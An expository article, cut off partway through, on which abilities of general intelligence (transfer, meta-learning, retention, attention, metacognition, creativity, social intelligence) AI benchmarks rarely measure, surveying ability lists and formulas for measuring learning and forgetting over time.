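# Abilities that tests of machine intelligence rarely measure

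## What an intelligence test measures and what a gap in testing is

A test of machine intelligence gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its responses. AI companies publish these scores when they release a system, researchers use them to compare systems, and both cite them in arguments about how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats it as roughly a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities.

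Most well-known tests of machine intelligence cover knowledge, coding, mathematics and problem solving. A person starting a new job also needs to apply what she learned in her last one, remember next month what she learned this week, ignore the chatter around her desk, notice when a task is beyond her ability, and work out what her colleagues want. Far fewer tests measure whether AI systems can do these things.

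### How a benchmark works

The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to know about, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that turns answers into a score. The paper uses the example of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. One such problem might be to work out how many rolls a baker sells in all if she sells 40 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is exact match, the percentage of problems for which the system's final answer equals the correct one.

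Tests of machine intelligence used to measure a bare *model*, which is the neural network itself. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that training has adjusted until the network produces useful output. Developers put a *harness* around a model to get it to do things like book a flight or repair a program. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the harness as everything around the loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, including the tools, the handling of memory, the permissions, and the rules for when to retry or stop. A model in a harness that can act in this way is an *agent*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. Burnell and colleagues compare the effect of a harness to giving a person a calculator. A harness can change what a test measures.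 For example, if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory for history.

Even with the model and harness fixed, the result depends on the scoring rule. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but a careful grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Output also varies between attempts, so testers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and gets three independent tries, a company could honestly report either the chance that all three succeed, which is 0.75³ or about 42%, or the chance that at least one succeeds, which is about 98%.

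To compare a system with people, testers need a *human baseline*, meaning the scores of a described sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which means making similar errors and being unsure in similar places. Such a comparison can establish less than it seems to, because a system can reach human-level performance without performing in a human-like way.

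### Why a score is not yet an ability

An *ability* is a capacity that a system uses across many tasks, such as memory or planning. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls tasks instruments and abilities constructs, meaning that researchers can't observe abilities directly and have to infer them from task results. The inference can be wrong in either direction. Driving requires spatial ability, for example, but someone with excellent spatial ability may still fail a driving test because of poor eyesight. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how AI researchers nonetheless tend to report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

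*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can be less valid if it also requires other abilities. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from a multiplication error. A narrow choice of questions can also make a test less valid. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on that exam is poor evidence that someone can solve problems with awkward numbers.

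*Data contamination* is a third, and it is specific to systems that learn from huge quantities of text. If the test questions, or close relatives of them, were in the training data, the model may be recalling answers that the testers think it is working out. This can happen without bad faith. A slower version occurs when developers spend years improving their methods against one popular benchmark and end up with methods that particularly suit that benchmark. The standard precaution is to keep some tasks private.

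A test score can differ widely from the ability it is meant to measure. Hernández-Orallo recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that did respectably on a number of IQ tests. They had seen the types of question beforehand and had written a routine for each. The program could do nothing else, and no one would call it intelligent. A test can also understate ability. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which one of its earlier models found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed because the scoring rule did not allow for it.

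### The abilities that tests neglect

*Knowledge transfer* is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who can drive a car and therefore learns quickly to drive a van. Transfer can also do harm, so extra training on contract law might make an AI model better or worse at tax law. Psychologists call transfer near when the tasks resemble each other and far when they do not, and *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) applies the same scale to machines.

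*Meta-learning is* learning to learn, so that each new task takes less experience than the last. Someone who has learned three foreign languages usually picks up a fourth faster, even if it is unrelated to the others, because she has found out how she learns vocabulary. Similarly, an agent would show meta-learning if it needed 500 attempts to master its first unfamiliar video game but only 50 to master its tenth, and the games were equally hard.

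*Retention* means keeping earlier knowledge and skills over time and while learning new ones. People can generally still ride a bicycle after ten years without riding one. A translation model trained further on medical documents may become worse at translating news, so its developer has reason to check. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens when training on the new task changes weights that the old task depended on.

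*Cognitive growth* is a lasting increase in the range of things a system can learn, caused by its own experience. A child who has learned to read, for example, can use books to learn things that nobody around her knows. Hernández-Orallo asks whether a six-month-old robot has progressed beyond its initial state in the way that toddlers do. The closest technical idea is probably *cumulative learning*, in which a system expands its knowledge and skills step by step without damaging those it already has. Cognitive growth requires more than accumulation, since adding entries to an address book doesn't improve its ability to learn.

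*Attention* is the ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest. It lets a party guest follow one conversation among twenty. An agent needs it to find the cancellation date in a two-hundred-page contract full of superseded amendments. Burnell and colleagues note that too much focus is also a fault, because a person or system has to stay alert to unexpected changes. For example, a guest absorbed in a conversation should still hear a fire alarm.

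Neural networks contain a component that engineers also call attention, and the shared name causes confusion. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, use a form called self-attention. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it scores how relevant the other available tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in these proportions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the word "bank" in a sentence that also contains "river". For "bank", the model takes a lot of information from "river" and very little from "were".

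This calculation happens in layer after layer, whether or not the task requires concentration. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention generally as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and argues that self-attention resembles biological attention less than earlier machine-learning versions did. Self-attention has no obvious part in which the current goal directs the selection. The closest process in psychology may be priming, where one word changes how people process the next. So having self-attention is not evidence that a model can stay focused on a task.

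*Multi-goal learning* is learning and pursuing several goals at once, including choosing between them when they conflict. A student with two exams on the same morning has to decide which subject to study the evening before. A customer-service agent may have to settle complaints quickly, keep customers happy and limit the cost of refunds, and no single reply will do best on all three. The ability depends on planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between rules, which psychologists call *executive functions*.

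*Metacognition* is knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A student uses it when she realises that she understands chapter three but not chapter four, and switches to studying chapter four. In an AI system, one sign of metacognition is calibration, which means that if a model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them should be right. The system also needs to act on that knowledge, for instance by checking a doubtful figure before it sends an invoice.

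*Creativity* is producing things that are both new and good for their purpose. A cook who turns leftovers into a dish that people ask for again meets both conditions. A model that chooses notes at random composes a new melody, but not a good one. Reproducing a famous song isn't creative either, because the song already exists. Quality is harder to judge than novelty, since tastes differ and a poem needs different standards from a bridge.

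*Social intelligence* is the ability to understand other minds and interact well with them. For example, a host uses it to notice that a guest wants to go home even though the guest has said the opposite. A tutoring system would need it to see that a pupil's wrong answers all come from one false belief about fractions, and to address that belief. Inferring beliefs and wishes in this way is called *theory of mind*. Social intelligence also includes cooperation, negotiation and a sense of what is appropriate, though many people treat theory of mind as the whole of it.

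### Where a system keeps what it learns

Several of these abilities require a system to change with experience, and today's systems can change in different places. One is the weights, which change during training. Training takes a lot of data and computing power, and developers normally stop it before release. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that most agents run on a frozen model because constant updates are expensive and complex. Some experimental methods alter the weights during use, but a test of a commercial system nearly always examines a network whose weights no longer change.

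A frozen model can still learn within one conversation from its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model may play a decent hand, but it will not remember the rules in a new conversation. As a result, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that works out a difficult request today has to start over when it gets the same request tomorrow.

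The usual way to change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights is to store notes. The harness, which is the software around the model, saves facts, corrections or reusable code and puts the relevant ones back into the context window when a similar task turns up. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such persistence as the mark of real learning during use. A model that thinks for an hour about one question may answer it better, but by this standard it hasn't learned unless something is retained afterwards.

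Each of these places involves a tradeoff, by their account. Weights take the most resources to update but give the most stable recall. Notes take few resources to write and are easy for people to inspect, but they help only if the system retrieves the right one. A summary can also leave out the reason for a decision, so that the system later undoes it. The context window is the quickest to use, but its contents are lost soonest.

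An agent's memory setup affects what a test measures. If an agent remembers a customer's preference after a month because the preference was saved in a file, the result is evidence about the harness's filing and retrieval as much as about the model, and a different harness might have lost it. If the tester instead wipes the notes and opens a fresh conversation for every task, the comparisons are clean, but the test cannot detect whether the system retains anything it learned after training. Bieger and colleagues complained in 2016 that most proposals for testing intelligence measured a system at a single point in time, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) makes much the same complaint about tests of agents.

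### Three kinds of gap

People who say that an ability is "not tested" may mean any of three things. The simplest is that nobody has proposed a test. Suppose everyone agrees that an office assistant should, over a year of work, become able to learn kinds of job it couldn't have learned at the start, but no one has written a procedure for checking whether it does.

Sometimes a test exists, but hardly anyone runs it. Suppose a university group publishes a good test of retention, in which a system learns an invented language over thirty sessions and sits an exam two months later. The test is slow and expensive. No AI company reports a score on it, and three years later the only results are for the four models in the original paper. Both this case and the absence of any test are *coverage gaps*.

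In the remaining case, people widely use the test, but it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to. For example, a popular attention benchmark might require a system to find the one odd sentence in a very long document. If that sentence is always the only one that mentions food, a keyword search would get full marks, yet companies would still advertise their models' scores as evidence of attention.

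Different kinds of gap need different remedies. If no test exists, someone has to invent one. If a test exists but isn't used, it needs money and an audience. If a test is invalid, it needs repair, which is often the hardest to arrange because the scores look reassuring. Gaps also close. Critics used to list reasoning among the abilities that tests ignored, but it is now among the most heavily tested, and the main open question is whether those tests are valid.

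Evidence about these gaps comes in several forms. Published lists of the abilities that a general intelligence needs provide a standard for checking the tests, but contain no information about the tests themselves. Counts of existing benchmarks show where test makers have put their effort, but they depend on how tests that involve several abilities are classified, and they include bad tests as well as good ones. Experiments can show whether a particular system displays an ability in a particular harness and under particular conditions. Researchers also check whether scores on different tests are correlated, and whether they predict success on other tasks and at work. They can use *factor analysis*, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many scores by a few hidden variables. If scores on a supposed attention test correlate strongly with scores on vocabulary tests but barely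 with scores on other attention tests, it probably doesn't measure attention.

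## Lists of the abilities a general intelligence needs

Finding the gaps in a set of tests requires a list of the abilities it should cover. If the list leaves out attention, the tests can look complete even though none of them measures attention. AI researchers have drawn up lists in workshops, psychologists have derived one from people's test scores, and Google DeepMind compiled another in 2026 from research across the cognitive sciences. How each list was made explains much of what it leaves out.

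### The 2012 roadmap

In October 2009 a group of AI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to human-level AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wanted systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

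Their list has 14 areas of ability: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, reasoning, attention, communication, social interaction, learning, planning, emotion, motivation, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skill. Each area has a few entries. Learning, for instance, covers imitation, reinforcement, dialogue, learning from media such as textbooks, and experimentation. They called their approach intuitive and didn't derive the list from data. They thought cognitive science couldn't yet supply a complete one. They cared less about the particular entries than about persuading test makers to start from a wide range of abilities, because someone who starts from a test environment tends to pick tasks that suit it.

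To test these abilities they proposed scenarios, each of which combines an environment with a set of tasks. The paper counts seven, though it describes them under six headings, and one of these, preschool, has a robot version and a virtual version. In the other scenarios, a system

- learns video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller;
- works through the school reading curriculum and takes the assessments that children take;
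- watches a film and retells it in words, or turns a story into a film;
- joins a high school class as an on-screen character and has to keep up with the other students;
- enters a stranger's house as a robot, finds the kitchen and makes coffee, a test that comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak of Apple.

Ten example tasks illustrate the scenarios. In one, a robot answers questions about its past and should remember events that brought unusually large or small rewards better than events at random times. The tasks cover seven of the 14 areas: learning, memory, reasoning, actuation, communication, social interaction, and modelling oneself and others. None covers perception, attention, planning, motivation, emotion, building and creation, or quantitative skill.

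That count is a little unfair to Adams and colleagues, who wanted a full set of tasks to cover every area. Their scenarios also require some of the missing abilities, since a robot needs vision to find the kitchen and planning to make the coffee. But although attention is on the roadmap's list, it appears in neither the scenarios nor the example tasks. Transfer isn't on the list. Adams and colleagues mentioned transfer learning by name only in the coffee scenario, as something the robot would almost certainly need, though they also expected video-game players to apply skills from one genre to another. They acknowledged other gaps, including artistic work, negotiation and leadership, and jobs such as rescue work that combine many abilities.

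They also suggested measuring progress by how much of the list a system covers. A system that did well on tasks covering half of the areas, in several scenarios, would have made very substantial progress toward AGI, and one that covered 90% would be almost there. These percentages depend on how the list divides abilities into areas. Counting, simple arithmetic and measurement together make up one area, and every form of learning makes up another, so each area counts for the same seven percentage points.

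### Testing abilities instead of tasks

Adams and colleagues saw a weakness in any long list of tasks, because a developer could write a separate routine for each one, as Sanghi and Dowe did with IQ tests.

Hernández-Orallo makes this problem part of his case for *ability-oriented evaluation*, which measures what a system can do or learn across many tasks. He accepts testing a system on its task when it has only one, as a chess program does. But people will give a household robot or a digital assistant jobs that its makers never foresaw, so no list of jobs can show whether it is any good. The tester needs to know whether it has the abilities that unforeseen jobs will require.

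He writes the score of a system on a set of tasks as a weighted average:

score = p₁ × R₁ + p₂ × R₂ + … + pₙ × Rₙ

Here R₁ is the system's expected result on the first task and p₁ is that task's weight. The weights add up to one. A system that gets 100% on mathematics tasks and 20% on social tasks scores 92% if mathematics has 90% of the weight, and 60% if the two have equal weight. Hernández-Orallo also describes worst-case scoring, which takes the lowest result and would give this system 20%. The score therefore depends on the choice of tasks and weights as well as on the system, and a list of abilities is one way to make that choice less arbitrary.

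It remains hard to find tasks that require a given ability. Hernández-Orallo discusses a long-running competition for planning programs. It didn't test whether a program could recognize that a problem called for planning, because the designers had built the programs only to plan. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, objects to single tests, such as making coffee, for other reasons. A system either passes or fails, so the result can't show gradual improvement, and success at one task doesn't establish that a system can adapt to others. He prefers batteries of many tasks, like those used to test human intelligence.

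### What human test scores show

Psychologists have been building such batteries for over a century, and the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory* is their best-known classification of the results. Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll based it on factor analysis. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, but less reliably on mental rotation, the two vocabulary tests probably share an ability that mental rotation doesn't need. Carroll reanalysed 461 sets of test data in this way for a 1993 book.

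The theory puts general ability, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction and knowledge of words, at the bottom. Psychologists keep revising the middle level. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities as typical. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a recent version with 17, three of them unconfirmed, and mentions experts who would accept as many as 20.

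*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an influential list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They include fluid reasoning, general and specialist knowledge, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, reading and writing, several kinds of speed, and the processing of sights, sounds and smells. The 16 do not include attention, metacognition, creativity or social intelligence. Social intelligence is partly covered by the narrow abilities, since *Intelligence across humans and machines* (Da Silveira and Lopes, 2023) lists knowledge of behaviour as a kind of specialist knowledge.

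Some of these absences result from the method, factor analysis, which can find an ability only if people differ in it and someone has included tests of it. Da Silveira and Lopes point out that psychologists began studying intelligence because they were interested in how individuals differ, whereas AI researchers wanted to reproduce what people have in common. If nearly all adults were equally good at following one speaker in a noisy room, their scores would hardly vary and no factor would appear, even though a machine that couldn't do it would be at a serious disadvantage.

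Attention also turns out to be several abilities. In *How do we measure attention?*, Treviño, Zhu and colleagues (2021) gave 636 people 14 tests, six from laboratory research and eight that clinicians commonly use to assess attention. The scores fell into five groups. Three were recognisably about attention: how much a person can attend to at once, how well they search, and how long they stay focused. Repeating strings of digits and doing arithmetic each formed a separate group, so the researchers concluded that neither should count as a test of attention. An AI benchmark that used the digit test to measure attention would be mislabelled in the same way.

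Transfer is missing for a different reason. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* defines fluid reasoning as solving novel problems without relying on earlier learning, so a good test of it gives people no chance to use what they learned elsewhere. The paper also notes that the theory classifies abilities and doesn't explain how mathematical skills develop, so cognitive growth is outside the theory's scope too.

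Psychologists also disagree about how much the broad abilities matter. Some argue that the separate scores add almost nothing once you know a person's general score. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, reply that the statistical models behind this view assume a dominant general factor from the start. They analysed scores from people aged 9 to 19 with a method that maps the links between tests without assuming a common cause. The main broad abilities still showed up as clusters, and learning and retrieval looked like separate parts of long-term memory. Working memory and control of attention together appeared central to the network. So attention may matter a great deal in human intelligence, even though the theory doesn't list it as a separate broad ability.

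In people, these abilities are all positively correlated, so a good score on one is some evidence about the rest. The same may not be true of machines, which is a reason to test each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) attempts this with ten equally weighted parts based on CHC theory.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues based their 2026 list on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, as well as test scores. It has ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several basic faculties to work together. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness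 in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

They propose to measure the ten abilities in three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each ability. The tasks should isolate the ability, stay private, vary in format and range from easy to very hard for people. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, testers give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high school diploma in the United States), because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

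In the last stage, testers build a profile of the system by working out, for each ability, what percentage of the sample it beats. A system that outscores 700 of 1,000 people on memory and 100 of them on attention is at the 70th percentile for memory and the 10th for attention. The profile shows the weakness in attention, which an average would hide.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten abilities matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but it doesn't mean that half the people are worse than the system at all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (½¹⁰) would be below the median on every one. The real share is higher because human abilities are correlated, but most people would still be better in at least one ability than a system just above every median.

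Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in test coverage for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They add executive functions in their announcement of the framework, which also launched a contest to build new tests. They think perception, problem solving and world knowledge already have many useful benchmarks, though a lot of the good ones are public and therefore open to contamination. These are the judgements of well-placed experts, who give no count of tests and don't separate abilities that have no test from those whose tests few people run.

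Their own list has a gap under learning. It names six kinds:

- forming concepts;
- associating things that occur together;
- learning from reward and punishment;
- learning by watching others;
- acquiring skills through practice;
- learning languages, including programming languages.

The list's six kinds of learning include neither transfer nor meta-learning. Some related abilities appear elsewhere in the list, with analogy under reasoning and choosing a good way to study under metacognition. But a system could master all six kinds of learning and still take as long over its hundredth task as over its first. Tests for every entry would cover learning completely by the list's standard, yet they would not detect this lack of improvement.

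Burnell and colleagues left creativity out on purpose. One reason is that the quality of a product is hard to judge, especially when it has features that nobody has seen before. They add that novelty and quality may simply be features of intelligent behaviour in general, which would make creativity hard to isolate. They propose to test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing many different ideas, switching between ways of thinking, and world knowledge.

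These reasons explain why creativity is hard to test, but they don't show that a general intelligence could do without it. Testing the ingredients of creativity, such as varied ideas and knowledge, is a weak substitute, because someone can have plenty of both and still never write a story worth reading.

### Where the lists agree

The table compares the three lists on the abilities that AI tests tend to neglect. The CHC column refers to the version with 16 broad abilities.

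| Ability | Adams and colleagues | CHC theory | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge transfer | Not listed; mentioned in scenarios | No | No |
| Meta-learning | No | No | No; choice of learning strategy comes under metacognition |
| Retention | Yes, under memory | Yes, under long-term storage and retrieval | Yes, under memory |
| Cognitive growth | Not listed; allowed for in the design requirements | No | No |
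| Attention | Yes | No broad ability | Yes |
| Multi-goal learning | Partly, under planning and motivation | No | Partly, under executive functions |
| Metacognition | Partly, as self-awareness and self-control | No | Yes |
| Creativity | Yes, under building and creation | No broad ability | Left out; some ingredients included |
| Social intelligence | Yes | One narrow ability | Yes |

Only retention appears on all three lists, and those entries mostly cover keeping information over time, not whether learning something new damages what a system already knows. The two lists made with AI in mind also agree on attention and social intelligence, and largely on metacognition. Two groups working 14 years apart, using different methods, both thought that a general intelligence needs these abilities, which makes their absence from tests harder to excuse.

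The list by Burnell and colleagues includes setting goals, keeping to them and resolving contradictions between them, but it has no entry for learning to pursue several goals at once.

No list has an entry for transfer, meta-learning or cognitive growth, probably because the lists describe what a system can do at a given time. Testers can see these three abilities only by comparing a system's performance at different times or after different experiences. Adams and colleagues came closest to including growth. They adapted an earlier set of design requirements so that a system could change its own structure as it developed, without a programmer's help, but they never made this an area to test. People who use these lists to look for gaps in tests will therefore tend to miss all three abilities.

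### Whether a human list suits machines

All three lists come from the study of people, so they may include abilities that machines don't need and leave out abilities that only machines have.

Burnell and colleagues accept that both are likely, and call their list a starting point. To limit the first problem, they define abilities by what a system achieves, not how. For example, they don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because that division concerns the human brain, and ask only how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. This deals with human mechanisms that machines may lack, but it doesn't show that machines need all ten abilities. They say researchers still have to establish how each ability relates to performance in the real world.

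Burnell and colleagues mention some abilities that only machines have, such as sensing distance with lasers and generating images directly, but leave them to future versions. They do include one, the direct reading of text. People read with their eyes or fingers, but a language model receives text already split into tokens. Burnell and colleagues would require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This requirement works because the human and the machine end up doing comparable things, whereas a percentile score has no meaning for an ability that no human has.

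Even when a list of abilities is right, the tests based on it may not measure those abilities in machines. Hernández-Orallo notes that psychologists worked out which test questions reflect which abilities by studying only humans. For example, people with quick reactions tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, but there is little reason to expect this of computers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about transferring human test batteries to AI. A standard procedure makes a measurement repeatable, but the same score may still mean different things in a person and a machine.

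An alternative is to define intelligence without reference to people. Hernández-Orallo describes a test made of letter series, such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". A computer generates the series and calculates the difficulty of each from the program needed to produce it, without relying on people's judgments of difficulty. People did worse on the series with higher calculated difficulty, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. Other researchers extended the idea to every environment that a computer could simulate, giving each a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description, so very simple environments dominate the score. Which environments are simple depends on the programming language. When researchers gave a related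 test to people and a basic learning program, the results did not reflect the real difference between them.

Adams and colleagues had a more basic objection to the mathematical approach. Its definition of intelligence averages over all possible environments, but human intelligence is biased toward the kinds of environment in which people develop. Anyone who claims that a system has reached *human-level* intelligence therefore needs a list of human abilities, even if a machine could do without some of them. To find out more generally what a system can do, testers would also have to include abilities that people lack.

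## How to measure learning, transfer and retention over time

Testing for transfer, retention or cognitive growth requires measuring a system more than once and choosing carefully what to measure and what to compare it with. In the 2010s, before large language models became common, a group around Kristinn Thórisson at Reykjavik University developed formulas for this that are still a good place to start.

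### Why one measurement is not enough

Bieger and colleagues, like Hernández-Orallo, start from the premise that a general system will meet situations its designers did not foresee. They add that it can deal with many of these only by learning. Its central property is therefore that it changes, which a test on a single day does not measure. Suppose two customer-service agents both settle 80% of complaints today and so get the same test score. A year from now, one still settles 80%, while the other has learned from its mistakes and settles 95%.

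Even a system that starts with extensive knowledge needs to keep learning, because some of the knowledge it will need doesn't exist yet when it is built. *Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) gives the example of air traffic control, where rules and directives can change from one day to the next. A system that helps controllers has to adopt a new directive almost at once and keep everything else it knows.

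In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2015) wrote that few if any proposals existed for evaluating learning capacity, transfer, the decay of learned skills or cognitive growth. This was a judgement by specialists rather than a count of proposals. There seems to be no count from that period for attention or multi-goal learning either.

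The paper describes what a good test environment would need. Testers should be able to build tasks easily, and to combine, split and scale them with predictable effects. They should also be able to generate new tasks automatically from a specification, and to analyse how complex the tasks are and how much they resemble each other. The paper lists 11 properties that testers should be able to adjust or guarantee. These include how much the system can observe and control, whether it can undo its actions, whether the world keeps changing while it decides, and how many causal chains run in parallel, which matters for testing several goals at once.

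The paper sketches a small programming language for describing tasks. About twenty lines describe a task in which an agent moves across a plane to a target, gaining 10 points on arrival and losing one for every step before that. A tester can change a line or two to make the target swing from side to side, or to delay what the agent sees by one step. Such changes produce a family of tasks with known differences, which a test of transfer requires.

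### Measuring what earlier training contributes

Bieger and colleagues write P(X, A, K) for the performance of system A, with knowledge K, on task X. They define knowledge as the beliefs, skills and priorities that experience can change, while A includes whatever stays fixed. In an agent built on a frozen language model, K would be the stored notes and the contents of the context window, and A would include the weights.

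A test of transfer uses the same system throughout, so the notation can omit A. Let K₀ be the system's knowledge at the start, K(X) its knowledge after training on task X, and K(X, Y) its knowledge after training on X and then Y. Let T(Y, K) be the number of practice rounds it needs to reach a target score on Y, starting from knowledge K.

A hypothetical warehouse robot learns to stack shelves (X) and then to load vans (Y), with a target score of 0.9 on each task. Without training on X, it needs 100 rounds of training on Y to reach the target on Y. After 60 rounds on X, it needs only 50 on Y. Its score on Y before any practice on Y is 0.1 without the training on X and 0.4 with it.

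| Measure | Calculation | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer | P(Y, K(X)) | 0.4, against 0.1 without X |
| Training-time transfer | T(Y, K₀) − T(Y, K(X)) | 100 − 50 = 50 rounds saved |
| Composite time | rounds on X + T(Y, K(X)) | 60 + 50 = 110 rounds |
| Forgetting | P(X, K(X)) − P(X, K(X, Y)) | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Robustness | P(Y, K(X)), where Y is an altered version of X | 0.6 on shelf-stacking with a blurred camera |

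Training on X first reduces the rounds needed for Y from 100 to 50, but X itself takes 60. The total rises from 100 rounds to 110, so X was not worth learning for the sake of Y alone. The same is true if the robot is limited to 100 rounds, because 60 rounds on X leave only 40 for Y, too few to reach the target.

The verdict changes if X also saves 50 rounds on a third task. Learning X and the two later tasks then takes 60 + 50 + 50 = 160 rounds, whereas learning the two later tasks without X takes 200. The verdict also changes if a round on X is much cheaper than a round on Y, for example because the robot can practise shelf-stacking in a simulator but needs a real van to practise loading. And the company may want its shelves stacked for their own sake, which would make the fall on X from 0.9 to 0.7 a drawback of learning Y.

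Bieger and colleagues say that similar methods can measure forgetting but give no separate formula for it, so the table uses the obvious one. The result can be negative, as when learning a second language improves a person's command of the first. The formula for robustness is the same as for raw transfer, but the tester looks at how performance falls as conditions move further from those of training. For example, the tester might add more and more noise to the camera image and plot the scores.

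Evaluators can measure the effort of learning by counting the practice rounds a system needs to reach the target. Bieger and colleagues also propose counting the knowledge the system has to add to get there. The two counts can differ a lot because many learning programs go over the same data repeatedly.

### A test with reversed controls

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this kind on five learning programs. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Once a program could keep the pole up for an average of 195 time steps over 100 attempts, the researchers reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right. After the program had learned the reversed controls, they restored the original ones. Comparing the first phase with the third shows how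 much the program forgot.

All five programs did extremely badly when the controls reversed, and most did even worse when the original controls came back. Only OpenNARS for Applications, a program based on a general reasoning system, did about as well in the third phase as in the first. Two of the others, which learn by estimating the value of each action in each situation, lost the skill but reached the success level faster in every new phase. They do poorly on measures of forgetting but well on training time, so a tester should report both.

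Forgetting also depends on the amount of training in between. The researchers trained one program on the reversed controls for 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 attempts, and the longer it trained on them, the worse it did afterwards. A figure for forgetting therefore means little unless the tester also states how much new training the program had.

Some of the collapse was unavoidable, because the two versions of the task contradict each other and the programs had no signal showing which one they faced. In a variant that included this signal, three programs improved, but the other two never reached the success level. Eberding and colleagues also sorted the pole's angles and speeds into a few ranges for only some of the programs, which they acknowledge gave those programs knowledge the others lacked.

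### Knowing how different two tasks are

To interpret a transfer score, testers need a measure of the distance between tasks. Saving 50 rounds on task Y after learning task X would be more impressive the less the two tasks had in common. One option is the near-to-far scale in *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, but testers could use it only after someone had established the distances.

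Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argue that the field lacks the theory to do this. Engineers in other fields understand their tasks well enough to vary one property at a time and see how a design responds. AI researchers, they say, mostly pick tasks case by case, without a general account of their properties. A *task theory* would let researchers compare tasks, describe them at different levels of detail, break them into parts and build new ones to specification. They could also use it to estimate a task's complexity and the time and energy it requires.

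*FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) describes an early prototype based on a first draft of such a theory. The prototype assembles tasks from parts such as objects, motors, sensors and goals. In one task, a car has to cross a finish line as fast as possible on a limited supply of fuel. The tester can turn this into a parking task by requiring the car to stop between two points, or can add friction or a second dimension. The tester then knows exactly what has changed between the two tasks. However, the prototype handles simple physics, and there is no comparable way to work out how different contract law and tax law are.

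### Testing for understanding

Even with a good measure of distance, nobody can test a system on every task it might meet. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson therefore propose testing whether the system understands what it has learned. They argue that a system that has only memorised which events go together has no systematic way to adapt when conditions change, whereas one that knows the causes can work out what will still hold. They illustrate their four proposed tests with an electronic circuit that has delays between its parts and adds three inputs, each 0 or 1.

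- *Prediction*: given the inputs, the system says what the output will be and when. It should also reason backwards, so that if the output is 3, all three inputs must have been 1.
- *Goal achievement*: the system has to switch on one output within ten time steps while it controls only two of the inputs and keeps another signal at zero.
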